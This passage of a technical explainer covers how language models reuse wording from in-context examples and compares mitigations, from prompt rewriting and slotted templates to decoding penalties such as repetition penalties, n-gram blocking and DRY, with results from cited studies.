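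Some of these failures were not copying errors, since the model also had to find the right clause in the contract and put it into JSON, a structured data format. The three open models scored above 90% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), so their earlier failures may have come largely from not understanding what the task required. Copying random keys is a more direct test, because the model has little else to do. On that test, the open models scored between 42.8% and 67.2% before fine-tuning, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 99.2%.

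The model made two main kinds of error. Sometimes it miscopied text in the middle of a passage, for instance by writing "Ipv" where a key had "IPv". At other times it kept copying the source text after the requested passage had ended.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues measured the margin at each step, meaning the logit of the next source token minus the highest logit of any other token. Correctly copied tokens mostly had large positive margins. Drift tended to occur where the margin was slightly below zero, and overrun where it was slightly above. If a correct token leads by 0.3, a penalty of 0.5 on copied tokens would replace it. The same penalty might stop an overrun. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a constant to the margin instead on one model, but it barely helped. The margins at drifts and at true endings overlap, so a fixed adjustment pushes both in the same direction. A fixed penalty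 seems likely to have the same problem.

Small error rates also add up over a long passage. If a fix causes a mistake in 0.5% of tokens, a 140-token passage will come out intact only about half the time. A test of copying that a task requires should therefore include long passages and require an exact match, since a score based on similar wording would obscure these errors.

Larger models have had difficulty with exact copying too. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tasks included repeating two-symbol strings of 128 to 4,095 units and turning a list of 200 to 500 numbers into a Python list. Every model failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%.

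In a further test of three models, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols to make a string of 1,000 symbols, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied the string less accurately when more of the repeated blocks survived unchanged. This would be expected if models copy partly by matching the recent context, as induction heads do. When the same few symbols occur in a hundred places, matching them does not identify which place to copy from.

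These strings were deliberately awkward, and the researchers had set some of the models to think little or not at all before answering, so the results don't imply that such models will misspell a donor's name. They do suggest that the copying a task requires relies at least partly on the mechanism that many fixes try to weaken, and that it can fail more easily than one might think. Long identifiers and repetitive tables are good test cases because the damage is likely to appear there first.

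A tester who doesn't want to write all the prompts from scratch can start with CopyDiversity, the dataset that Eisenstadt and colleagues built for their work on faster generation. It has 800 prompts for training and 200 for validation, of 17 types, sorted by how much copying they call for:

| Copying required | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10.6% | Output a user profile again exactly as given |
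| Medium | 11.7% | Summarise an article briefly, then quote two sentences from it |
| Light or none | 77.7% | Describe a world where people can share dreams |

The heavy and medium prompts can test whether the model still copies when it needs to, and the rest can serve as ordinary work. However, if the validation set has the same mix as the whole, it contains only about 21 heavy prompts, so a single failure moves the score on them by nearly five percentage points. The prompts that Eisenstadt and colleagues print as illustrations also don't include a worked example whose format the model should follow but whose wording it should not copy. This case matters most here, so the tester will have to write prompts for it.

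A test of whether a fix harms a model's ordinary work should use a task the model can usually do before the fix. Ali and colleagues checked their pruned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The small version of GPT-2 scored 21–24% in each group of subjects both before and after pruning. Blind guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the model had no measurable knowledge for the pruning to damage, and a simpler task would be a better check.

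## Rewriting the examples so that there is less to copy

Many people who use a language model can change little about it except the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to some of its newest models, even tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and to stop asking for token probabilities. But anyone who can write a prompt can edit its examples.

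Editing the prompt leaves the model's induction heads unchanged, so it can only remove the earlier matches that they rely on, change what follows those matches, or add text that favours a different continuation.

### Describing the task

The easiest change is to add a sentence describing the task, such as "Count the vowels in each word." The arrow after "Octopus" still matches the two earlier arrows, so an induction head will still raise the logits of 2 and 5. But the model no longer has to infer the task from two examples, so the logit of 3 should rise too.

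Ali and colleagues tested descriptions of this kind on four grammar tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form. They also combined the descriptions with pruning, their method of removing neurons linked to copying. The table shows their accuracy figures averaged over prompts with one to four examples.

| Model | Examples only | With description | With pruning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
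| GPT-2 Small | 29.0% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Bloom 560M | 43.8% | 45.3% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 85.8% |

The description helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and number of examples. The exception was Bloom 560M with three examples, where accuracy fell from 48% to 43%. Ali and colleagues describe the two fixes as complementary, which seems fair for GPT-2 Small. But for Llama 3 8B, the description added almost nothing once they had pruned the model.

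This experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the description reduced copying. Suppose one example is "go → going" and the question is "swim". A model could wrongly answer "going", which is copied from the example, or just repeat "swim", which is a different mistake. A description might correct either one, and either correction would raise accuracy.

I expect a description would help the charity less, because it is already clear that the task is to write a thank-you letter.

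### Telling the model not to reuse wording

A more direct approach is to tell the model not to copy the examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to an older model, warns that models can repeat sample phrases verbatim and recommends an instruction to vary them. It includes a prompt with such an instruction and one of the replies, but no measurements.

The prompt for a phone company's customer service agent includes the sample phrases "Let me check that for you—one moment, please" and "I'll retrieve the latest details for you now." When a customer asked about using the service in France, the model varied the phrases by splicing them together: "Let me check the latest details for you—one moment, please." The reply still shares "for you—one moment, please" with the first phrase, long enough to count as a match under a five-token threshold. One reply is very weak evidence, but it illustrates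 how a model can follow the instruction and still reuse pieces of an example.

The newer guide for GPT-6.2 has no advice on copying from examples. Its most closely related text is a sample instruction that the model should not copy or closely paraphrase its own reasoning in the final answer.

An instruction not to copy the examples doesn't remove any of the matches. For it to work, other parts of the model have to lower the logits that the induction heads have raised, or raise the logits of other words.

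In the closest experiment, from *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The secret word appeared in none of the stories, but its theme often did. When given "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about an old stringed instrument and its bow. Five of the seven models matched the word to the story 64–79% of the time, and the other two scored slightly below 50%.

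Holtzman and West also gave models the word without asking them to keep it secret. For Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction to keep the secret lowered the score by 20 to 27 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score was 78% either way. They report that the word appeared in no story under any condition. If that includes the stories written without a request for secrecy, the instruction wasn't what kept the word out.

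For the charity, this suggests that "Do not mention the boiler" could produce a letter that leaves out the boiler but still dwells on warm rooms. A stricter instruction can make the model avoid too much. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid any associated themes, imagery or word choices, readers who could guess any word found the secret in only 2 of 210 stories, down from 45. But the models wrote stories that were conspicuously far from the secret. Given "patience", one described a man smashing a plate and driving at over ninety. A model told to avoid everything associated with the boiler letter might also avoid its friendly tone.

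Giving the model something else to write about may work better. In another condition, the prompt told the model to focus on a second, unrelated word. With Llama 4, readers then matched the real secret no better than chance (51%), but they matched the second word 71% of the time. The effect was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The charity can use its real subject as the second one, so its prompt might say "Describe what members will do with the books."

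This is only indirect evidence about verbatim reuse, because the prompts named a single word and contained no sample text, and the test measured whether a reader could detect a theme.

Quoting an unwanted sentence to forbid it puts a second copy in the prompt, and an induction head can match that copy as easily as the first. It seems safer to state what the model may reuse: "Keep the charity's name, the layout and the sign-off from the sample. Write every other sentence from scratch." This instruction probably works best after the examples, since OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 tends to follow whichever of two conflicting instructions is nearer the end of the prompt.

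### Varying the examples

When a prompt has several examples, its writer can vary what follows each match. Suppose the prompt contains three old letters and the draft has reached "Your kindness will". If all three letters continue with "keep", an induction head that divides its attention equally among them gives all its weight to "keep". If they continue with "keep", "help" and "bring", each word gets a third of the weight, which makes it easier for the model to produce a word that suits the books.

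By the same reasoning, anything the model should copy ought to stay constant across the examples. If the charity's name and sign-off are identical in all three letters, the heads will make the model much more likely to repeat them. The sentences between them should share as little wording as possible.

Anthropic similarly recommends examples that vary enough to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. In a June 2026 version of its guide, it suggests three to five examples. It also says users can ask Claude to judge how diverse their examples are.

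The same guide says that examples should closely mirror the actual use, but this may increase copying, because the more an example resembles the new case, the more of its sentences would fit there unchanged. A letter about donated toys probably has more sentences that could be reused in a letter to a book donor than a letter about a boiler does. Choosing a less similar example may not reduce quality much. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) found no significant improvement from picking examples by their similarity to the question rather than at random. However, they measured the quality of answers to questions posted online, not how much the answers copied.

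Ali and colleagues ran a small test of variety in short answers. They gave Llama 2 7B equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews as examples, instead of leaving the mix to chance. Accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.1% with two examples, stayed at 92.0% with four, and rose by only 0.1 percentage points with six. A mix of two labels is a very limited kind of variety, and again the test did not count copying errors. The charity can't learn from this test or the guides how many borrowed sentences it would avoid by using three different letters.

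### Shortening the examples

Shortening an example removes sentences the model could copy. It also leaves fewer matching tokens that an induction head might attend to. However, it is hard to know which parts of an example the model needs.

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, automated the search with delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to find the smallest input that still causes a bug. The software divides the prompt into pieces and tests whether any piece is enough on its own or can be deleted. It accepts a shorter prompt only if the model's output still matches the original, then repeats the process on that prompt. When it can't delete anything, it tries smaller pieces.

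The prompt had 1,749 characters and two linked examples. Each example broke a request for a Python function into numbered constraints and joined them in a logical expression. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two temperatures, the procedure removed an average of 65.3% of the characters in the whole prompt, including the instructions around the examples, and 60.7% of those in the examples alone. The reduction for the whole prompt ranged from 38.4% with Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% with Llama 3.3 70B.

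The software removed 42.6% of the characters in labels such as "P1", the smallest share, and 72.6% of those in notes explaining how one example related to the next. In the shortened prompt that Alfageeh and colleagues print, it even deleted the line "Do not include the example in your response", and the output still passed.

That deletion doesn't show that such instructions are useless. Alfageeh and colleagues did not measure copying, and their pass condition compared only the logical expressions, so a phrase copied elsewhere in the output could have gone unnoticed. They also tested the shortened prompt on the same two questions they had used to shorten it. Even then, only four of the six models matched the original output in all ten repeat runs at temperature zero.

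The result also depends on the model. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens, but other models averaged less than 50% accuracy with its shortened prompt. Gemma 2 9B kept about 90 tokens, and the other models averaged 96.7% accuracy with its version. A heavily trimmed example is therefore worth testing again after switching models.

The charity could adapt the method by accepting a deletion only if the draft kept its layout and sign-off and a reader still liked its tone. I doubt that it could remove anything like 65%, because the tone of a letter comes from the sentences that trimming would delete, whereas a logical expression needs little more than its structure.

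### Replacing the content with slots

We can replace specific content with a label for the kind of thing that belongs there, instead of deleting it. Suppose a shop uses its description of a kettle as an example when prompting for a description of a desk lamp. The draft ends "Perfect for slow Sunday mornings", which suits a kettle better than a lamp. The shop could rewrite its example in two stages.

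| Version | Text in the prompt | What the model can still copy |
|---|---|---|
| Full example | Meet the Harrow kettle. It boils a litre in two minutes, and the cork handle stays cool in your hand. Perfect for slow Sunday mornings. | Everything |
| Slotted template | Meet the {product}. It {does its main job, with a figure}, and the {part} {benefit to the user}. Perfect for {occasion}. | "Meet the", "Perfect for" and the slot labels |
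| Schema | Write three sentences, about 25 words in all. Name the product. Give one measured fact and one thing the customer will feel. Suggest an occasion for using it. | The wording of the instructions |

In the slotted version, "Perfect for" still matches, but "slow Sunday mornings" no longer follows it. The schema keeps none of the original wording, so "Perfect for" no longer matches.

When the shop replaces its example sentences with labels, it loses their tone and level of detail. "The cork handle stays cool in your hand" shows the model how small a physical detail should be. With only labels to follow, the model could just as easily fill {benefit to the user} with "improves your productivity" and {occasion} with "everyday use". More exact labels help, such as {a particular time of day and what the customer is doing}, but at some point an example sentence takes fewer words. As a compromise,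 the shop can keep one complete sentence, preferably about a product so different that the sentence couldn't be reused for a lamp.

Slots also create new ways to fail. The only continuation of "Perfect for" in the prompt is now an opening brace, so an induction head will raise the brace's logit, and the published description may contain "{occasion}". This is embarrassing but easy to catch by searching for braces.

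Template phrases are harder to deal with. If the shop uses the template for 200 products, it may get 200 descriptions that begin with "Meet the". That is fine if the shop considers the opening part of its format. If it doesn't, it should use the schema.

A slot can also lead the model to invent a detail, such as a figure for the lamp that the shop's notes don't include. OpenAI describes a similar problem in which a model told always to call a tool may make up the inputs when it lacks the information. The shop can add the instruction "Leave out anything that the notes do not cover."

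Studies of older chatbots offer some direct evidence on abstracted examples. Some of these chatbots searched a large collection of conversations for a message similar to the new one and used the reply to it as a guide. *Skeleton-to-Response* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that these systems tended to simply repeat the old reply.

To reduce copying, one dialogue system blanked out parts of the reply it retrieved. For the new message "Do you like banana", the system might find "Do you like apple" and its reply, "Yes, apple is my favorite". One network compared the two messages and selected which words of the reply to keep, leaving a skeleton such as "Yes, ___ is my favorite". Another network then wrote a reply from the skeleton and the new message.

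Cai and colleagues measured the edit distance between each new reply and the old one, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. This is close to a measure of copying. Replies written from skeletons were further from the old reply than those written from the complete text. Annotators also preferred the replies written from skeletons, giving them an average score of 2.747 out of 5, against 2.581 for the others.

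Giving the system several skeletons at once lowered the score to 1.976. Cai and colleagues think the skeletons differed too much for the system to select which one to use. Modern models probably handle this much better, but this result is a reason to test a varied set of templates before relying on it.

*Controlling Dialogue Generation with Semantic Exemplars* (Gupta, Bigham and colleagues, 2020) went further and replaced all the words in each example reply with semantic frames, which are labels for general kinds of event, thing or relationship. "Eggs are very beneficial for your body" became FOOD, USEFULNESS, BODY-PARTS. In a conversation about vegan food, the system turned these labels into "Vegan food can be good for your health."

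They compared the frame system with an earlier one that used words from the example. When each conversation had ten example replies, used one at a time, the frame system's replies overlapped less with the example's words and word pairs, scoring 0.161 on the standard BLEU-2 scale against 0.214 for the earlier system. Yet they kept more of the example's meaning, containing 62.5% of its frames against 36.0%.

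The two systems also used different models, GPT-2 for the frame system and an older kind of network for the earlier one, which may explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues built a GPT-2 system that used words from the example, which is a fairer comparison, but they report ratings for it and not overlap. Annotators rated the frame system 2.52 out of 3 for coherence and the word-based one 2.19. This is good evidence that frames improved the replies, but the evidence that they reduced copying is weaker.

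The same study illustrates this loss of detail. An example reply about going to "the store" was converted into a set of frames that included BUSINESSES. The new reply, in a conversation about a supermarket, mentioned a trip to the bank. The label covers both stores and banks, but it omits the reason for going.

Both teams trained their systems to fill in skeletons or frames, whereas the shop would rely on a model's general ability to follow a template. That ability is now very good, so I expect slots to work at least as well in a prompt, but these older results don't show how much slots would reduce copying there. A direct test would be to give one current model each of the three versions of the kettle description, in separate prompts, and ask it to describe many other products. The measures would be the number of runs of five or more tokens shared with the full kettle text, the number of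 leftover labels, and ratings of tone from people who don't know which version produced each description.

### Showing the model what to avoid

Negative examples take the most work, because someone has to find or write a bad answer to go with each good one. Gao and Das gave models pairs of answers to the same question, one marked preferred and the other less preferred. In the fullest version of the method, the model first described how the preferred answers differed from the others, then answered a new question.

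They tested this on questions from Reddit, using the highest- and lowest-rated replies as the pairs. With two ordinary examples, ChatGPT did better than with no examples on about 64% of questions. With contrasting pairs and the analysis, this rose to 76%. Answers the model wrote without examples worked about as well as low-rated human replies for the negative half of each pair, which saves some effort.

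These figures measure the quality of the answers. Gao and Das compared the answers with top-rated replies and used other models to estimate what readers would prefer. They did not compare the answers with the examples in the prompt, so a model could have scored well while borrowing phrases from the preferred replies.

A negative example meant to discourage copying repeats the text that the model should avoid. The charity would naturally choose a bad draft containing "Your kindness will keep our members warm all winter", marked as too close to the sample, so the sentence would appear in the prompt twice. An induction head that follows the basic rule will match both copies regardless of the label, so the model has to use the label to overcome a stronger tendency to copy. Some methods avoid this by putting the negative text in a separate prompt and subtracting its influence during decoding.

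The analysis may be more useful to the charity than the pairs. In one version of the experiment, the model summarised what distinguished the good answers, and the final prompt contained the summary but none of the examples. This did better than using no examples, but often worse than keeping the pairs. The charity could ask a model to describe the tone, structure and level of detail of its old letters, check that the description quotes nothing, and use it in place of the letters, so that the prompt contains no old sentences for an induction head to find.

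### Replacing the examples with a task vector

A task vector goes further than a written description by replacing the examples with an activation saved from an earlier run. This requires software that can read and change the model's activations, so it is possible for models with downloadable weights but not through an ordinary chat service. The user also has to find a layer where the vector works, usually by trying several on questions with known answers.

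Hendel and colleagues found that the vector preserves most of the benefit of the examples on simple tasks. Ali and colleagues later found that pruning improved the vectors, but they too judged them by accuracy and did not count how often an answer produced with a vector matched one of the original examples.

Copied answers are still worth counting in the new run, even though it has no example text, because the vector comes from a position where copying may already have begun. In "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Plum →", an induction head in an early layer could attend to the 2 and the 5 and add information about them at the last arrow. If the user saves the activation from a later layer, the vector could contain that information and push the model towards answering 5 for "Octopus". Averaging vectors from many sets of examples should weaken the influence of any particular answer while keeping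 what the sets have in common. To check whether a vector still carries answers from its examples, a tester could make one vector from examples with the answers 2 and 5 and another from examples with 4 and 6, and see whether the model's wrong answers change with the vector.

A task vector is a poor substitute for the charity's old letter. One vector may not be enough for so complex a task, and removing the letter also removes the charity's name, layout and sign-off, which the model was supposed to copy. The charity would have to put them back into the prompt.

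## Penalising or blocking repeated spans

Anyone who runs a model with their own software can leave the examples as they are and change the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. The software lowers the scores of tokens that would repeat earlier text, then picks the next token. Some rules depend only on whether a token has appeared before. Others also depend on the tokens leading up to it, which makes them better suited to preventing copied sentences.

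### Penalties on single tokens

The most widely available setting is the repetition penalty. For every token *v* that has already appeared, the software changes the logit *z* as follows:

$$z'_v=\begin{cases} z_v/\theta & \text{if } z_v\ge 0\\ z_v\times\theta & \text{if } z_v<0\end{cases}$$

Users often set θ between 1.1 and 1.3. At θ = 1.3, a logit of 20 falls to about 15.4. The rule multiplies negative logits by θ because dividing them would move them closer to zero and make their tokens more likely.

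Presence and frequency penalties subtract an amount instead:

$$z'_v=z_v-\alpha_p\,[c_v>0]-\alpha_f\,c_v$$

Here *c* is the number of times the token has appeared, and the bracket equals 1 if it has appeared and 0 otherwise. If both penalties are 0.5, the logit of a token that has appeared four times falls by 2.5.

All three penalties ignore word order. They penalise the word "members", the commas and the charity's name as much in a new sentence about books as in the old one about the boiler.

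The harm from repetition penalties is easiest to see in structured output, which has to repeat the same punctuation. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model for JSON that fitted 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the outputs still valid at θ = 1.3 came from specifications that required almost nothing.

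To see why the collapse happens, suppose the right token is a closing brace with a logit of 20, and the runner-up has not appeared before. Setting θ = 1.3 lowers the brace's logit by 4.6, so the runner-up overtakes it unless the brace led by more than that. At θ = 1.1, the logit falls by only 1.8.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change an unpenalised model's probabilities, but it can change the size of the penalty, which also depends on whether each logit is positive and how large it is. Hollows ran five models twice at θ = 1.3, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted, always taking the top token. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs, whereas a presence penalty gave identical text both times. A value of θ that works well on one model may therefore be far too strong or too weak on another.

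Hollows removed this dependence by applying the penalty to log-probabilities, which in effect raises each seen token's probability to the power θ. But this version does little to a token whose probability is close to 1. If the next word of a copied sentence has a probability of 0.95 and the most likely alternative has 0.03, θ would have to exceed 68 to reverse their order.

In the vowel prompt, a repetition penalty that covers the examples lowers the logits of 2 and 5 even when one of them is the right answer. A test that only includes cases where the right answer doesn't appear in the examples would therefore overstate the penalty's benefit.

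### Blocking sequences of tokens

N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text:

$$z'_v=-\infty\quad\text{if the last } n-1 \text{ tokens followed by } v \text{ have appeared before}$$

With *n* = 4, and counting each word as one token for simplicity, the model cannot write "keep" after "Your kindness will". It also cannot write the charity's full name if that is Mill Lane Community Centre, because "Centre" would complete a four-token sequence that is already in the sample. A larger *n* allows longer names but also longer copied phrases.

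A more selective version forbids only sequences found in the prompt, so the model can still repeat its own output. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the manual for part of the company's Transformers library, documents it as `encoder_no_repeat_ngram_size`. In the manual's example, Alice writes that she loves cats and asks Bob what he loves. A small model had Bob repeat her words, but with *n* = 2 his reply became "My cats are very cute."

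This is close to what the charity needs, but the prompt also contains the name and the facts about the new donor. The underlying component takes the forbidden text as an input, so a programmer could give it only the sentences about the boiler. The model could then still use the name, unless one of those sentences contained it.

The same library has a similarly named setting, `encoder_repetition_penalty`, with the opposite effect. Values above 1 make tokens from the prompt more likely, which is meant to keep summaries close to their source.

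### DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a match with earlier text, and the penalty grows with the length of the match. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, give the formal definition. For each candidate token *v*, the software finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the current text that also occurs earlier with *v* straight after it. If that run has *n* tokens, then

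$$z'_v=z_v-\lambda\beta^{\,n-L}\quad\text{if } n\ge L$$

and otherwise the logit stays as it is. The study used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and *L* = 2.

Suppose the draft starts a new paragraph with "Your", the sample contains the whole boiler sentence, and the model would give each next word of that sentence a probability of 95% without a penalty. The last column shows that probability after the penalty, assuming the penalty applies to no other candidate token.

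| Next word of the old sentence | Tokens matched so far (*n*) | Penalty in logits | Probability of copying the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| kindness | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| will | 2 | 0.8 | 90% |
| keep | 3 | 1.4 | 82% |
| our | 4 | 2.5 | 62% |
| members | 5 | 4.3 | 21% |
| warm | 6 | 7.5 | 1% |
| all | 7 | 13.1 | Below 0.01% |
| winter | 8 | 23.0 | Below 0.01% |

DRY would reduce the chance of the model completing the nine-word sentence from about 66% to almost zero. It would reduce the chance of the model copying at least the first five words only from 81% to 44%. These settings should therefore be much better at preventing whole borrowed sentences than fragments.

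DRY has no effect on the vowel prompt. "Octopus" is new, so only the arrow before the answer matches earlier text, and DRY does not penalise a one-token match.

DRY is off by default. The original code for text-generation-webui's *DRY* sets β to 1.75, *L* to 2 and λ to zero, so the user has to raise λ to turn the penalty on. *llama : add DRY sampler*, the code change that added the method to the program llama.cpp, also sets λ to zero by default.

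#### Sequence breakers

Some text has to repeat, such as the labels in a form or the speakers' names in a script. DRY therefore has a list of sequence breakers, by default the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match cannot extend back past a breaker, and the breakers themselves never receive a penalty. In the example above, the paragraph break stops the match from extending into the previous paragraph.

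Weidmann and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on tables and scripted dialogue, with and without DRY's sequence breakers. Without the breakers, DRY penalised a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps, compared with 1.2% when they were used.

The charity's name contains no breaker, so the default list does not protect it within a sentence. By the formula, "Community" would lose 0.8 logits and "Centre" 1.4, which can easily be too small to change the output when the model assigns those words a high probability. Later words in a longer name would lose much more. Users can add a distinctive word from the middle of the name to the list, which would restart the match there.

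Breakers also limit the penalty on some unwanted copying. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that text with at most *g* tokens between breakers cannot receive a penalty above λβ^(*g*−1−*L*). For *g* = 5 that is about 2.5 logits, however often the text recurs. In their tests on six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers. The same cap would apply if a sample record contained the line "Delivery note: left with neighbour" and a model copied the note into a new record.

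### Which settings cover the prompt

A setting can prevent the first copy of an example only if it counts the tokens in the prompt. The *sampling_params* documentation for vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, states that the repetition penalty counts tokens in both the prompt and the output, while the presence and frequency penalties count only those in the output. The *sampling params* guide for SGLang, a similar program, makes the same distinction. In Transformers, the repetition penalty also counts the prompt by default, but a 2025 code change, Hugging Face's *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor*, lets programmers exclude it.

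| Software | Setting | Text it counts |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM and SGLang | Repetition penalty | Prompt and output |
| vLLM and SGLang | Presence and frequency penalties | Output only |
| Transformers | Repetition penalty | Prompt and output, unless a programmer excludes the prompt |
| Transformers | Prompt-only n-gram blocking | Prompt only |
| llama.cpp | Repetition penalty | The last 64 tokens by default |
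| llama.cpp | DRY | The whole context by default |
| Google Cloud | Presence and frequency penalties | Output only |

The 64-token window in llama.cpp is too short for most letters. Once the draft is 64 tokens long, the window contains only the draft, and the penalty no longer depends on the sample. The penalty also still damaged JSON with the short window. Hollows found that 12% of llama.cpp's outputs were valid with this window at θ = 1.3, compared with 29% in the main test on the same program.

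vLLM's settings do not include DRY or n-gram blocking. There is an option called `repetition_detection`, but it only ends the generation when the output repeats itself. A better tool for the charity is `bad_words`, a list of strings the model may not produce. The program blocks the last token that would complete a listed string, so the charity could list a few phrases from the boiler letter and leave its name off the list.

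Users of hosted models have fewer options. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* listed presence and frequency penalties from −2.0 to just under 2.0, both based on the generated text. They might stop a letter from thanking the donor three times, but they don't penalise words for appearing in the old letter. Other hosted models may not accept either penalty.

### How well DRY reduces repetition

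Weidmann and colleagues compared DRY with the other rules on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their nine families of prompts were:

- dialogue that tends to loop
- long chats
- creative writing
- structured formats
- text with necessary repetition
- exact copying
- deliberately planted loops
- ordinary prompts with little risk of looping
- paraphrased versions of prompts

The main test produced 16,566 texts of up to 256 tokens each. The researchers measured how often a new token extended a span that had already appeared, using minimum span lengths of four and eight tokens.

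| Method | Steps extending a span of 4 or more | Steps extending a span of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Placebo | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0% |

DRY reduced the extension of shorter spans by 47% and of longer ones by 81%, as expected from a penalty that grows with the length of the match. The placebo, which altered random tokens as often as DRY altered matching ones, made almost no difference, which is good evidence that DRY works because it targets matches.

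The n-gram blocking result is odd. The study reports a setting of *n* = 4, but blocking every repeated four-token sequence should have made the first figure zero. A setting of 6 or 8, which the researchers also considered, would fit both figures.

Contrastive decoding, which here penalised tokens that a smaller model also favoured, did worse than no intervention. No smaller model from the same family was available for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the researchers compared it with itself, which makes the method meaningless. Leaving that model out changes the rate only from 14.5% to 14.0%. Both models received the same examples, so the result provides little evidence about contrasting two prompts.

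Larger models repeated themselves less, but DRY still helped. It cut the repetition rate for shorter spans from 8.8% to 4.2% in Llama 3 70B and from 7.6% to 3.9% in the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

Three human annotators also judged each of 600 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model. For avoiding loops, they preferred DRY 48% of the time and no intervention 7% of the time, with the rest ties. They saw no clear difference between the two in fluency or formatting. When DRY was compared with a repetition penalty of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting 64% of the time and the penalty's 8% of the time. Some annotators complained that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists or produced the wrong speakers' names.

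None of the study's nine families tests whether a model reuses the wording of a worked example when it answers a new question, and the main measure counts copying from the prompt and repetition of the model's own output together. DRY penalises both in the same way, so it should reduce long borrowings from an example if its search reaches back far enough. The study limited the search to the last 1,024 tokens, and a prompt with several letters could easily be longer. Nobody has yet reported how many borrowed sentences DRY removes in a task like the charity's.

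### What happens to copying that the task requires

Weidmann and colleagues also used three benchmarks to check whether each rule damaged Llama 3 70B's general ability. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Method | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
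| DRY | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram blocking | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |

N-gram blocking is a poor default because it lowered scores by 7.8 percentage points on MMLU and 10.9 on GSM8K. DRY looks harmless on these tests, but they rarely require long exact copies.

The prompts for exact copying and necessary repetition should have filled that gap. DRY roughly halved the rate at which tokens extended earlier spans on prompts with necessary repetition, such as refrains and repeated labels, and also lowered it on the exact-copy prompts. Weidmann and colleagues present both results as favourable, but a correct copy consists almost entirely of tokens that extend an earlier span, so a lower rate could mean either fewer loops or more incorrect copies. The study does not report how many copies were correct.

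Chen and Wang gave two models 12 tasks that required repeating a supplied text exactly, such as writing a sentence five times or a chorus after every verse. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 95% of the time without DRY and 10% with it. Qwen3 4B's success rate fell from 91% to 12%, and nearly all its remaining successes were choruses, whose short lines end in sequence breakers.

These tasks require several copies, but the formula implies that a single long quotation would fail too. If a quoted contract clause contains no breakers, the match is 24 tokens long by the 25th token, and the penalty exceeds 100,000 logits. That is too large for any model's confidence in the next token to overcome, so anyone who wants an exact quotation should switch DRY off.

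DRY also harmed mathematical reasoning in these smaller models. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 91.9% for Qwen3 4B and from 83.4% to 78.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, it fell from 83.0% to 68.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 50.2% to 38.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Mathematical working repeats the same expressions many times, and DRY makes each repetition less likely. In one case Qwen3 4B correctly derived (*a* + 5)(*b* + 2), then gave its final answer as (*a* + 5)(*a* + 2).

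The two studies disagree about GSM8K, perhaps because their models differ greatly in size. Chen and Wang also let DRY search back 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. When they used the shorter range on MATH-500, Qwen3 4B recovered 5.0 points but still scored 9.2 points lower than without DRY.

Chen and Wang propose a penalty based on how many times a continuation has occurred instead of the length of the match. It restored mathematical accuracy to roughly the untreated level, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the length limit. But it would not stop the model from copying the charity's boiler sentence, which appears in the prompt only once, because the penalty starts only when the same 24 tokens have already led to the same next token at least twice.

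### Rewording that passes an exact match

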